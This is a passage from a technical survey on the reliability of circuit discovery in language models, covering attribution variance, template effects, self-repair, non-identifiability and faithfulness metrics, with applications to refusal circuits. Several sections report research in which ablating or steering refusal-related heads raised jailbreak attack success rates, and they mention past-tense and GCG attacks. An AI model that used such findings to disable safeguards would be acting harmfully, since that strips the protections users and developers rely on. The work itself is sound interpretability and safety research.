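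With EAP, the standard deviation of the scores was often larger than their mean (a coefficient of variation above 1). EAP's scores were generally smaller than the exact ones in this test, but Syed and colleagues had found overestimates in a different model and task. The error therefore has no consistent direction that researchers could correct for.

A small calculation shows how this variation can change a circuit. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.10 and 0.09, and the threshold falls between them. The researcher scores both on 100 independent prompts. If each edge's scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two edges vary independently, the difference between their sample averages has a standard deviation of

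$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{100}}$$

For $\sigma = 0.05$ this is 0.007, and the two edges come out in the wrong order in about 8% of samples. For $\sigma = 0.12$, which is slightly more than the mean, it is 0.017, and the order is wrong in about 28% of samples. Two researchers with separate samples would disagree about the order roughly 14% of the time with the smaller $\sigma$ and 40% with the larger.

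With the larger variation, it would take about 576 prompts to bring the error back down to 8%. The errors would be smaller if both edges tended to score high or low on the same prompts. A real search involves thousands of edges, and many may lie close to the threshold. Edges with large effects would appear in nearly every circuit, while those near the threshold would appear in some circuits and not others.

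### New samples, new data and new wording

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits by repeating EAP-IG searches in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They changed the data in three ways.

Bootstrap resampling produced 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so each new dataset repeated some prompts and left out about a third of the original ones. The experiments also used new data generated from the same source and paraphrased versions of the prompts. The overlap figures are averages over pairs of circuits.

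| Change to the data | Overlap, all models and tasks tested | Overlap, the five combinations common to all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| New data from the same generator | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The averages in the middle column cover different sets of tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the very simple SVA prompts. The last column, calculated from their detailed results, uses the same tasks throughout. It also leaves out GPT-2 small's result on SVA, an overlap of 1.00 in the first two tests, which is not very informative because that circuit had a single edge under most settings.

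In small circuits, a difference of a few edges lowers the overlap a lot. The default search on IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama returned seven edges, and two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an overlap of 5/9, or 0.56. None of the three averages in the last column shows that a model has switched to a different way of doing the task.

Resampling the original data disturbed the circuits more than generating new data did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But a bootstrap average should vary about as much as an average over a fresh sample of the same size, so the datasets may have differed in some other way. Circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's, also suggests this. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI,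 the average error was 0.66 with bootstrap samples and 0.15 with newly generated data, and resampling alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The bootstrap result is good evidence that these circuits were unstable, but the comparison with the other two tests is less reliable.

The Llama circuits were also less stable than GPT-2 small's. On IOI, the bootstrap overlap was 0.67 for GPT-2 small, 0.39 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.34 for its instruction-tuned version. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods don't scale easily to more capable models. But the two families differ in design and training as well as size, so we can't tell from these three models how much of the difference is due to size.

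ACDC is also unstable, although it patches edges directly and needs no gradients. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it on a task in which the model must repeat a word from earlier in a sequence. They drew three samples of words for each of five conditions, and ACDC selected different edges across samples within the same condition. Better estimates of each edge's effect would therefore not remove all of the instability. The different circuits performed the task about equally well, so the problem may be non-identifiability, where several circuits fit the evidence however much data is collected.

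### Changing the settings on the same data

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. For each task, they ran seven versions of the search on the instruction-tuned Llama and compared each resulting circuit with a "median" circuit chosen to represent all seven.

On Greater-Than, the lowest overlap with the reference circuit was 0.086. The reference had 28 edges, the other circuit had 10, and they shared 3. The other circuit was found by combining scores across prompts by their median instead of their sum, and by taking replacement values from a counterfactual prompt instead of an average. Changing only the source of the replacement values gave an overlap of 0.571.

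The lowest overlap on IOI was 0.071, for a circuit found by a version that averages the slope at only the two end points of the path. That circuit and the reference had 14 distinct edges between them and shared one. Circuits on SVA were more stable, with overlaps of 0.53 or more.

These results call for some caution because the circuits had only 3 to 33 edges. The IOI circuits also failed to match the full model's output on 69% to 82% of prompts, so their instability partly shows that different searches can fail in different ways. The Greater-Than result is more worrying because its two circuits barely overlapped yet had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19. Error alone would give a researcher no reason to choose between them.

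Two circuits can also have a low overlap entirely because they differ in size. For the base Llama model on IOI, one version of the search returned 448 edges and the reference had 7. Their overlap was 0.016, which is 7/448, so the larger circuit must have contained every edge of the smaller one, and the two searches differed only in where they stopped.

Circuits found with different settings do share some edges. In 330 searches for the Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, 94 in at least 30%, and about half of the 464 in fewer than 10%. The edge from the MLP in layer 10 to the output appeared in 92%. There seems to be a small stable core surrounded by edges that vary from circuit to circuit, although Méloux and colleagues caution that their measure counts every edge equally and so cannot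 show whether the core contributes most to the model's behaviour on the task.

### Changing the strength of the intervention

Instead of writing a second prompt, a researcher can create a counterfactual by adding random noise to the token embeddings and using the resulting activations as replacement values. A larger noise amplitude makes the counterfactual more drastic. Méloux and colleagues tried nine amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The circuits changed with the amplitude, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at about 0.2.

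Changing the noise amplitude also changes the question the experiment answers. Slight noise leaves the prompt mostly intact, so the search finds edges that respond to small disturbances. Strong noise destroys the prompt, so the search may find everything the model needs to read it. Both circuits are valid, but a researcher who tests only one amplitude cannot tell whether the result would hold at another.

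### Can a better score make circuits stable?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) offer a partial explanation of these findings in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They argue that some of the instability comes from a flaw in EAP-IG, some from real differences in how a model handles different prompts, and some from a misleading measure of circuit quality.

The flaw concerns how EAP-IG combines slopes. It gives every step along the path the same weight, even if the edge's activation barely moves in one step and jumps in the next. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies each slope by the movement in that step:

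$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right)$$

$M$ is the measure of the model's output, $x^k$ is the blended input at step $k$, $a^k$ is the edge's activation there, and $K$ is the number of steps.

A counterexample proves that EAP-IG's formula can rank two edges in the wrong order. It uses a path in three equal parts. One edge's activation changes by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over the three parts, while the slope of the output is 1, 0 and 1. Multiplying each change by its slope and adding the results gives the edge's true effect, 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67. EAP-IG instead multiplies the average slope, 2/3, by the total change, 5/3, and gives 1.11. Another edge's activation changes by 3 in total with a constant slope of 1/3, so its true effect and its score are both 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks the weaker edge first. The published EAP-IG scores are three times as large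 for both edges, which leaves the order unchanged. CEAP scores the edges at 0.67 and 1, which are their true effects.

The proof that CEAP ranks edges correctly covers cases in which the edges' contributions add up. Later layers of a real model combine contributions in more complicated ways, so CEAP's advantage there has to be tested. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and template, and tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. They were not consistently more faithful, so the gain was mainly in stability.

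This test was easier than the bootstrap test by Méloux and colleagues because each search covered only one template, a fixed sentence pattern with slots for different words. It does not show how much CEAP would raise the bootstrap average of 0.56. A better approximation also cannot remove the variation in exact effects, which Méloux and colleagues measured without any approximation.

### Different sentence patterns, different circuits

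Wu and colleagues separated the templates because they found that models use different edges for different sentence patterns, even when the task looks the same to a human reader. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. For SVA in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none across groups. The division was less sharp on Greater-Than, where most templates formed a continuum.

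Averaging over templates can produce a circuit that depends on their proportions. Suppose edge A scores 0.20 on one template and 0 on another, while edge B scores 0.09 on both. In an even mixture, A averages 0.10 and ranks above B. If only 40% of the prompts use the first template, A averages 0.08 and ranks below B. Collecting more prompts in the same proportions would make the averages more precise but would not show which edge belongs in the circuit. This could explain some of the variation between prompts that Méloux and colleagues measured.

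A circuit found on one prompt can reverse the model's answer on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for a prompt beginning "The senators like to watch" and applied it to "The teachers the parent", the start of a phrase such as "the teachers the parent likes". On the second prompt, the full model favoured the correct verb form by a probability difference of 0.12, but with the borrowed circuit it favoured the wrong form by 0.22. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.13. When they applied the second prompt's circuit to the first prompt, the correct form still led by 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model. This is a single pair of prompts, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur.

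Méloux and colleagues found a high overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, which seems to conflict with these results. The findings may differ because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over datasets, where the peculiarities of each prompt partly cancel out. Their paraphrases may also have changed the sentence structure less.

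Wu and colleagues hoped that sparse models, trained to have very few non-zero weights, might use one circuit for all templates. They tested code-writing models on tasks such as closing a quotation with the right mark. Reducing the non-zero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap between circuits for different templates from 0.31 to 0.34. Overlap between tasks also rose, so the increase may only mean that the smaller circuits reused more of the same components. Two dense models had higher overlaps between templates, at 0.37 and 0.38.

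They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can express a task in countless ways. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that a circuit found using a few templates may not describe how the model handles another template. All templates could still share a core circuit, which individual searches could miss or add different components to.

### Poor scores on single prompts

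A circuit that works well on average can still score very poorly on some prompts. The extreme scores remained when Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt, which suggests that they don't arise just because averaging leaves out edges those prompts need.

They measure unfaithfulness as

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|$$

where $Q$ is how far the output measure moves when the input changes from the counterfactual to the original prompt. A perfect circuit scores 0. Suppose the full model's output moves by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06. The gap is 0.05, but $U$ is 5. On another prompt the model's output moves by 0.60 and the circuit's by 0.48. That gap is more than twice as large, yet $U$ is only 0.2.

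The worst scores, including one of about 20 for an SVA prompt in GPT-2 small, mostly came from prompts on which $Q_{\text{model}}$ was close to zero. The raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues therefore claim that extremely poor scores usually come from dividing by a value near zero, not from a lack of important edges in the circuit. For the SVA prompt, $U$ rose from 0.27 with 31 edges to about 80 as the circuit grew, which would make no sense if the score simply reflected missing edges.

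Wu and colleagues also explain why the division has such a strong effect. When a model responds strongly to a prompt, the contributions of its most important edges grow much more than those of minor edges. When it responds weakly, the minor edges account for a larger share of the total, so a circuit of fixed size captures less of it. They support this with rank correlations across templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with some exceptions. Under this explanation, the circuit still leaves out more of the behaviour when the response is weak, although the missing part is spread over many edges of little individual importance.

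To fix this, they add up $Q$ over all the prompts before dividing, so that a prompt with a tiny response cannot dominate the result. This makes sense for judging a circuit overall, but it can hide failures on prompts where the model's decision is close. In the example above, a gap of 0.05 could reverse an answer that depended on a margin of 0.01.

Wu and colleagues reduced one source of resampling variance and explained most of the extreme scores on single prompts. They also found that much of the variance caused by rephrasing comes from templates, but they did not remove it. They did not vary the noise amplitude, the type of replacement value, or how scores are combined across prompts. The nearly separate circuits that Méloux and colleagues obtained by changing settings remain unexplained.

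### What can these tests tell us about refusal?

None of these experiments tested refusal. The models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the tasks had short prompts and a few acceptable next tokens. We therefore can't use the overlap figures as estimates for a refusal circuit in a larger model.

The statistical problem also affects methods such as SNIP and SafeNeuron, because they too score components on a sample of requests and apply a cut-off. It is harder to predict how large the problem is for refusal. Harmful requests vary far more in wording than the templates for SVA, which should make circuits less stable if models handle different wordings with different edges. But a well-trained model refuses firmly and in similar words each time, so the edges involved may have effects well above the threshold. The direct evidence is mixed. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, resampling the prompts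 hardly changed the ranking of components in some models but changed it considerably in others.

Comparisons between refusal circuits also need a baseline. Park and colleagues found an overlap of 0.07 between the attention heads for past-tense jailbreaks and those for GCG. If two searches with different samples of past-tense prompts would overlap by 0.8, the minimum Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest for calling a circuit stable, then the two attacks probably rely on different heads. If they would overlap by only 0.1, we could infer almost nothing about the attacks from the 0.07.

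## Is there a single circuit to be found?

A researcher who could measure every edge's effect exactly, with unlimited prompts, might still find different circuits for the same behaviour. The model may use different mechanisms for different prompts. Backup components may take over when she ablates the ones the model normally uses. Or several circuits may reproduce the behaviour equally well, so she could not choose between them by measuring more precisely.

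### One circuit, two mechanisms

A standard search averages its scores over the whole dataset and returns one circuit, so it cannot show that the model handles half the prompts differently from the other half. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) illustrated this problem in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by mixing arithmetic prompts, such as "10 + 50 =", with entity-binding prompts. In entity binding, the model has to remember which object is in which container, as in "The coin is in box A and the pen is in box B. Box A contains the".

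They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 prompts from each task, then with 300 from each, and kept the top 5% of edges each time. They scored each circuit's faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the gap between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component running on the counterfactual input. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1, and one that does no better than the counterfactual baseline scores 0. Scores can fall outside this range.

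| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on arithmetic | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both tasks. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search seems to have combined two mechanisms instead of finding one that serves both tasks. The 5% size limit left plenty of room for both, since it allows about 50,000 of this model's roughly one million edges.

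The outcome depends on the search method. With plain EAP, the same mixture produced a circuit that scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect served only one task. Mixing occurred in all ten combinations of model and task pair with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with EAP. Rai and colleagues say that mixing does not always happen, but can go unnoticed when it does.

### Variants of the same task

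Few researchers would mix arithmetic and boxes by accident, but a dataset for a single task could hide the same problem. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. For example, their prompts for indirect object identification (IOI) involved two or three people, identified by names or by labels such as "Person X". They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on others that differed in only one respect.

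A small drop in score might come only from the choice of test prompts. To allow for this, they calculated a noise floor for each variant:

1. Take the variant's own circuit and its 200 test prompts.
2. Draw two new test sets from those prompts, with replacement, and score the circuit on both.
3. Record the difference between the two scores.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the value that 95% of the differences fall below.

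The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. A circuit fails to transfer if its score on the new variant is below that of the variant's own circuit by more than the larger of the two floors. Rai and colleagues applied this rule to 136 pairs of variants across three models. Sequence completion, in the table below, requires the model to continue a repeated pattern.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
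|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task. Three of them compare IOI with names against IOI with letter labels, each in a different model. In GPT-2 small, the name circuit scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on the name prompts, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit. Other pairs qualify more narrowly. One entity-binding pair in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct qualifies with a shortfall of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

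For the 86 one-way pairs, Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other or that the two may partly overlap. Some of these results may instead arise because one of the circuits was poor. In Qwen, the circuit found on three-object prompts scored 0.44 on eight-object prompts, where the eight-object circuit scored 1.06. But the three-object circuit scored only 0.41 on three-object test prompts, where the eight-object circuit scored 1.55. Since it does badly even on the kind of prompt used to find it, its failure to transfer is weak evidence about mechanisms.

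The noise floor measures how much a fixed circuit's score varies with the test prompts, but not how much the circuit itself would change if the search used new prompts. When Rai and colleagues split one variant's prompts in half and searched each half, the two circuits had an overlap of 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. By edge overlap, the circuits in a typical one-way pair differ little more than two circuits for the same variant.

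### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups before searching for circuits. The version they tested works like this:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately with EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
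4. Run the ordinary search on each group.

Without task labels, the method split a mixture of IOI and sequence-completion prompts for GPT-2 small into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. The circuits for each task's groups scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other task. Circuits from random groups of prompts worked on both tasks.

Results within a single task were less clear. Clustering mostly separated the two variants in the seven pairs that had not transferred in either direction. But only four of these pairs produced circuits that clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random grouping produced a division in two of the seven. For pairs that had transferred in at least one direction, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

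Rai and colleagues call the clusters hypotheses because similar attribution scores do not prove that two prompts share a mechanism. The scores are approximations, and the clusters also depend on the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters the researcher chooses. For the tests within a single task, Rai and colleagues chose that number themselves because their automatic rule split the data too finely. Each cluster therefore needs a further test of whether its circuit works on the prompts inside it and fails on those outside.

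### Components that take over after ablation

Even an exact ablation can understate what a component normally does, because the rest of the model can compensate for its removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *The Hydra Effect* by ablating one layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. In their examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less.

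For ablations in the middle layers, these reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But DeepMind trained this model without it, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

Self-repair makes it unclear which component is responsible for an answer. McGrath and colleagues ask whether it is the layer that produces the answer in the intact model or the components that would take over if that layer were ablated. Even exact methods can disagree. One that measures what each component adds during an ordinary run will rank the usual layer highly, while one that measures the damage from ablation may rank it low.

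Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation. $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, which is what it adds to that logit without going through later components. Suppose a head adds 0.5 directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

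They found self-repair in several model families, but it was partial. The amount varied greatly from token to token for the same head, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Some of this self-repair comes from rescaling rather than from backups. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains has a larger effect on the logits. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the ablated head had added 0.5, and the divisor falls by about 2%. The remaining 14.5 is scaled up to about 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, and treat the figure as a rough guide.

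Another cause is that some neurons partly cancel what earlier components write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also stops the subtraction. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3, although nothing has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda found that these neurons differed between prompts. They advise researchers either to avoid zero ablation, which disturbs the size of the residual stream most, or to hold the normalisation divisor fixed.

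They conclude that a circuit search should still find the most important components, because a few usually matter far more than the rest and will stand out even after partial repair. The search may wrongly include or exclude borderline components if some are repaired more than others.

A search can look for dormant backups by ablating the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small on IOI. In the intact model, one known backup head adds only 0.07 to the correct name's lead over the wrong one. When the researchers remove the heads that normally copy the name, the backup head's contribution rises to 0.21, while that of a randomly chosen head stays near zero. A search that scored each head in the intact model could easily miss this backup.

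### Does refusal have backups?

The evidence on refusal shows redundancy more clearly than it shows self-repair. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) tested how many components are needed to steer four models away from refusing. Steering through 28% to 48% of the components reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect of steering through all of them. Steering through only the remaining components produced an attack success rate (ASR) of just 1.6% in Gemma2-2B and 3.3% in Phi4-Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral-3.2-Small and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B.

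The last two models therefore seem to have some refusal-related activity outside the main set. This redundancy may have been there all along. Showing self-repair would require removing the main set and measuring whether the other components then contribute more than before.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) studies attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, and reports that ablating 3% of them brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. The paper names self-repair as one limit on what ablation can achieve, citing Rushing and Nanda. Its experiments measured refusal and attack success rate, which cannot show whether other heads compensated.

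Zhou and colleagues sharply raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7b-chat by ablating a single attention head, so self-repair cannot fully compensate for the loss of every refusal component.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

Non-identifiability can occur with no noise, no backups and only one task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to check exhaustively. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

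There is more than one way to compute XOR from simpler steps. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that both are not. It could also check for each of the two acceptable cases separately:

| A | B | (A or B) and not (A and B) | (A and not B) or (B and not A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1st part 0, 2nd part 1: output 0 | 1st part 0, 2nd part 0: output 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1st part 1, 2nd part 1: output 1 | 1st part 0, 2nd part 1: output 1 |
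| 1 | 0 | 1st part 1, 2nd part 1: output 1 | 1st part 1, 2nd part 0: output 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1st part 1, 2nd part 0: output 0 | 1st part 0, 2nd part 0: output 0 |

The outputs agree in every row, so a researcher can't tell from them which method a network uses and has to look at the intermediate steps. These turned out to be ambiguous too.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

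They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons whose values matched the algorithm's steps. They tested each match by changing a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons, then checking that the outputs still agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to assign their steps to neurons. These causal tests are stricter than comparing outputs, but they still did not single out one explanation.

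The count of 85 may overstate the disagreement, because a working circuit with a harmless extra edge can count as a separate circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit would remove some of these duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in their experiments. They also question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

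### Would a real model have the same problem?

A language model is very different from a network with six hidden neurons, so these results may not apply to it. In the experiments, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model is much larger than these networks and also learns many more tasks, so the experiments do not settle whether it would have more interpretations or fewer.

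Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in real models should explain why. Some evidence suggests that it persists. Rai and colleagues cite Xi Chen and colleagues (2026), who showed that several circuits with low overlap can support the same task in a language model.

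Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. A developer who can use a circuit to predict and control a model's behaviour may not care that another circuit would work equally well. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, provided that researchers state their practical goal. They cite an earlier dispute over interventions that can activate pathways the model does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues argued that such interventions misrepresent the mechanism, and defenders of the method replied that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour.

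For safety, which circuits matter depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to remove a backdoor has to disable every circuit that can produce the backdoor's behaviour, so finding only one of several is a serious failure. A developer who wants to keep refusal working may need to preserve only one sufficient circuit. Someone who wants to explain why the model refused a particular request needs to know which circuit it used.

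In their later work on variance, Méloux and colleagues narrow the claim. They say the effect of one component is identifiable for a given prompt and counterfactual input, because a researcher can run the intervention and measure it. The ambiguity arises when she combines many such effects into one circuit for a whole behaviour. Méloux and colleagues argue that non-identifiability shows up as high variance, and recommend reporting how much the plausible circuits differ. But low variance would not rule out non-identifiability, because a search that always breaks ties the same way could return the same one of the 85 XOR circuits every time.

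### A dataset of fraud, weapons and self-harm requests

Suppose a researcher collects 200 harmful requests about fraud, 200 about weapons and 200 about self-harm, pairs each with a harmless request, and searches for a single refusal circuit. The predictions below are inferences from experiments on simpler tasks, not results from a safety study.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different harms use different mechanisms | A circuit found on one harm fails on the other two, while the mixed circuit works on all three | Find a circuit for each harm and test it on the others |
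| Backups take over | The model still refuses most requests after the researcher ablates the circuit, and other components contribute more than before | Measure every component's contribution before and after the ablation |
| Several circuits fit equally well | Searches return different circuits, each of which works on all three harms | Run each circuit alone on the same new requests from all three harms |

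Testing each circuit on requests involving other harms is the most informative first step, because low overlap is compatible with all three explanations. If the fraud and weapons circuits share few edges but each works on both harms, separate mechanisms don't explain the difference. If each fails on the other's requests, separate mechanisms become more likely, as long as both circuits work well on their own requests. The researcher should also search for a circuit in each half of the fraud requests, to see how much two circuits for the same harm differ.

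Backups and equally good circuits are harder to tell apart, because a backup can itself be a second sufficient circuit. A backup contributes little until the main components are ablated, as in the GPT-2 example. If both circuits contribute fully during an ordinary refusal, without any ablation, the model has parallel routes, and the researcher cannot name one of them as the route it uses.

Eswar and colleagues predict that a single set of rows, chosen using requests about both hate and crime, should make a model refuse in both areas, but they leave the test to future work. Success would show that one edit can cover both harms, but not that the model handles them in the same way, since a search on mixed data can combine two mechanisms. A better test of whether the model handles them in the same way would be to choose rows using hate requests alone and test them on crime, then do the reverse.

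The proportions of the mixture also matter, as they do with sentence templates. An edge that matters only for weapons requests might stay in the circuit when those requests make up a third of the dataset but drop out when they make up a tenth, and the published "refusal circuit" may then work poorly on weapons. Clustering the requests before averaging could reveal this, but the clusters might follow wording instead of harm, for example by separating questions from instructions. Including both questions and instructions for each harm would help show whether the clusters follow wording or harm.

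Different harms can also call for different replies. A model may flatly refuse to help with a weapon but answer a self-harm request with sympathy and a crisis line. The circuits for these two requests might then differ because the replies differ, even if the model detects both harms in the same way.

Conversely, separate parts of a model could recognise fraud and weapons, then pass their results to the same late components that produce "I cannot". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for features that different categories of refusal share, and for those specific to one category, but it reads activations only at the point where the model is about to respond. Separate recognition would show at earlier positions, which the paper leaves to future work.

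## What does a faithfulness score prove?

A high faithfulness score proves that a circuit's outputs were close to the full model's on one set of prompts, when everything outside the circuit was ablated in one particular way. It does not prove that the model normally uses that circuit. Several circuits can score equally well, and a single faithful circuit can combine two mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues found. Researchers nevertheless use the score both to guide the search for circuits and to judge the circuits they find.

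### Five properties of a good circuit

| Property | Meaning | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The circuit alone behaves like the full model, including its mistakes | Ablate everything else and compare the outputs |
| Sufficiency | The circuit alone keeps the behaviour | Ablate everything else and check that the behaviour remains |
| Necessity | The model loses the behaviour without the circuit | Ablate the circuit |
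| Completeness | The circuit contains everything the model uses for the behaviour, including backups and components that oppose it | Ablate the circuit and look for traces of the behaviour in the rest |
| Minimality | Every part of the circuit matters | Remove the circuit's edges one at a time |

Faithfulness and sufficiency are easy to confuse. If a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, a circuit that refuses all 100 is sufficient for refusal but not faithful, because it also refuses the 20 requests that the model answers.

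The other properties can conflict. Suppose heads A and B can each produce a refusal alone, while head N weakly opposes refusal. Head A is sufficient and minimal but not necessary, because B can still produce a refusal without it. A and B together are sufficient and necessary, but not minimal. A complete circuit needs all three heads. In a model with redundant routes, no circuit can be both complete and minimal, so a researcher has to decide which property matters for her purpose.

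### Calculating the score

The normalised score introduced earlier is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the correct answer's lead in the circuit ($C$), the full model ($G$) or the fully ablated model ($\varnothing$). Take a prompt on which "Mary" leads by 4 in the full model and trails by 2 when every component runs on the counterfactual input. If "Mary" leads by 2.5 in the circuit, the score is (2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.75.

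If the circuit instead leaves out a head that normally suppresses "Mary", and the lead rises to 5.5, the score becomes 7.5/6, or 1.25. This circuit does the task more strongly than the model, but it describes the model no more accurately than the first circuit, because both leads differ from the model's by 1.5.

A denominator close to zero also inflates the score. Wu and colleagues explained most of the extreme results on single prompts this way. For example, if "Mary" trails by 1.9 in the full model, by 2 with everything ablated and by 1.5 in the circuit, the score is 0.5/0.1, or 5.

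A faithfulness score therefore depends on how researchers average over prompts. Suppose the correct answer leads by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 0.5 in the circuit. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 85%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives about 288%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this choice substantially changed the score of a well-known hand-found circuit for IOI. The circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so an average near 100% can hide large errors in both directions.

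### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any ablation test. A researcher decides how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, what values to insert, and which token positions to insert them at. She also decides whether to destroy the original signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The seven earlier studies they compared each made a different combination of these choices.

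The last two choices can change what a test measures, even when both versions are called faithfulness. Patching a circuit's original values into a counterfactual run lets information from the original prompt leave the circuit and travel through other edges. Ablating everything outside the circuit blocks those paths.

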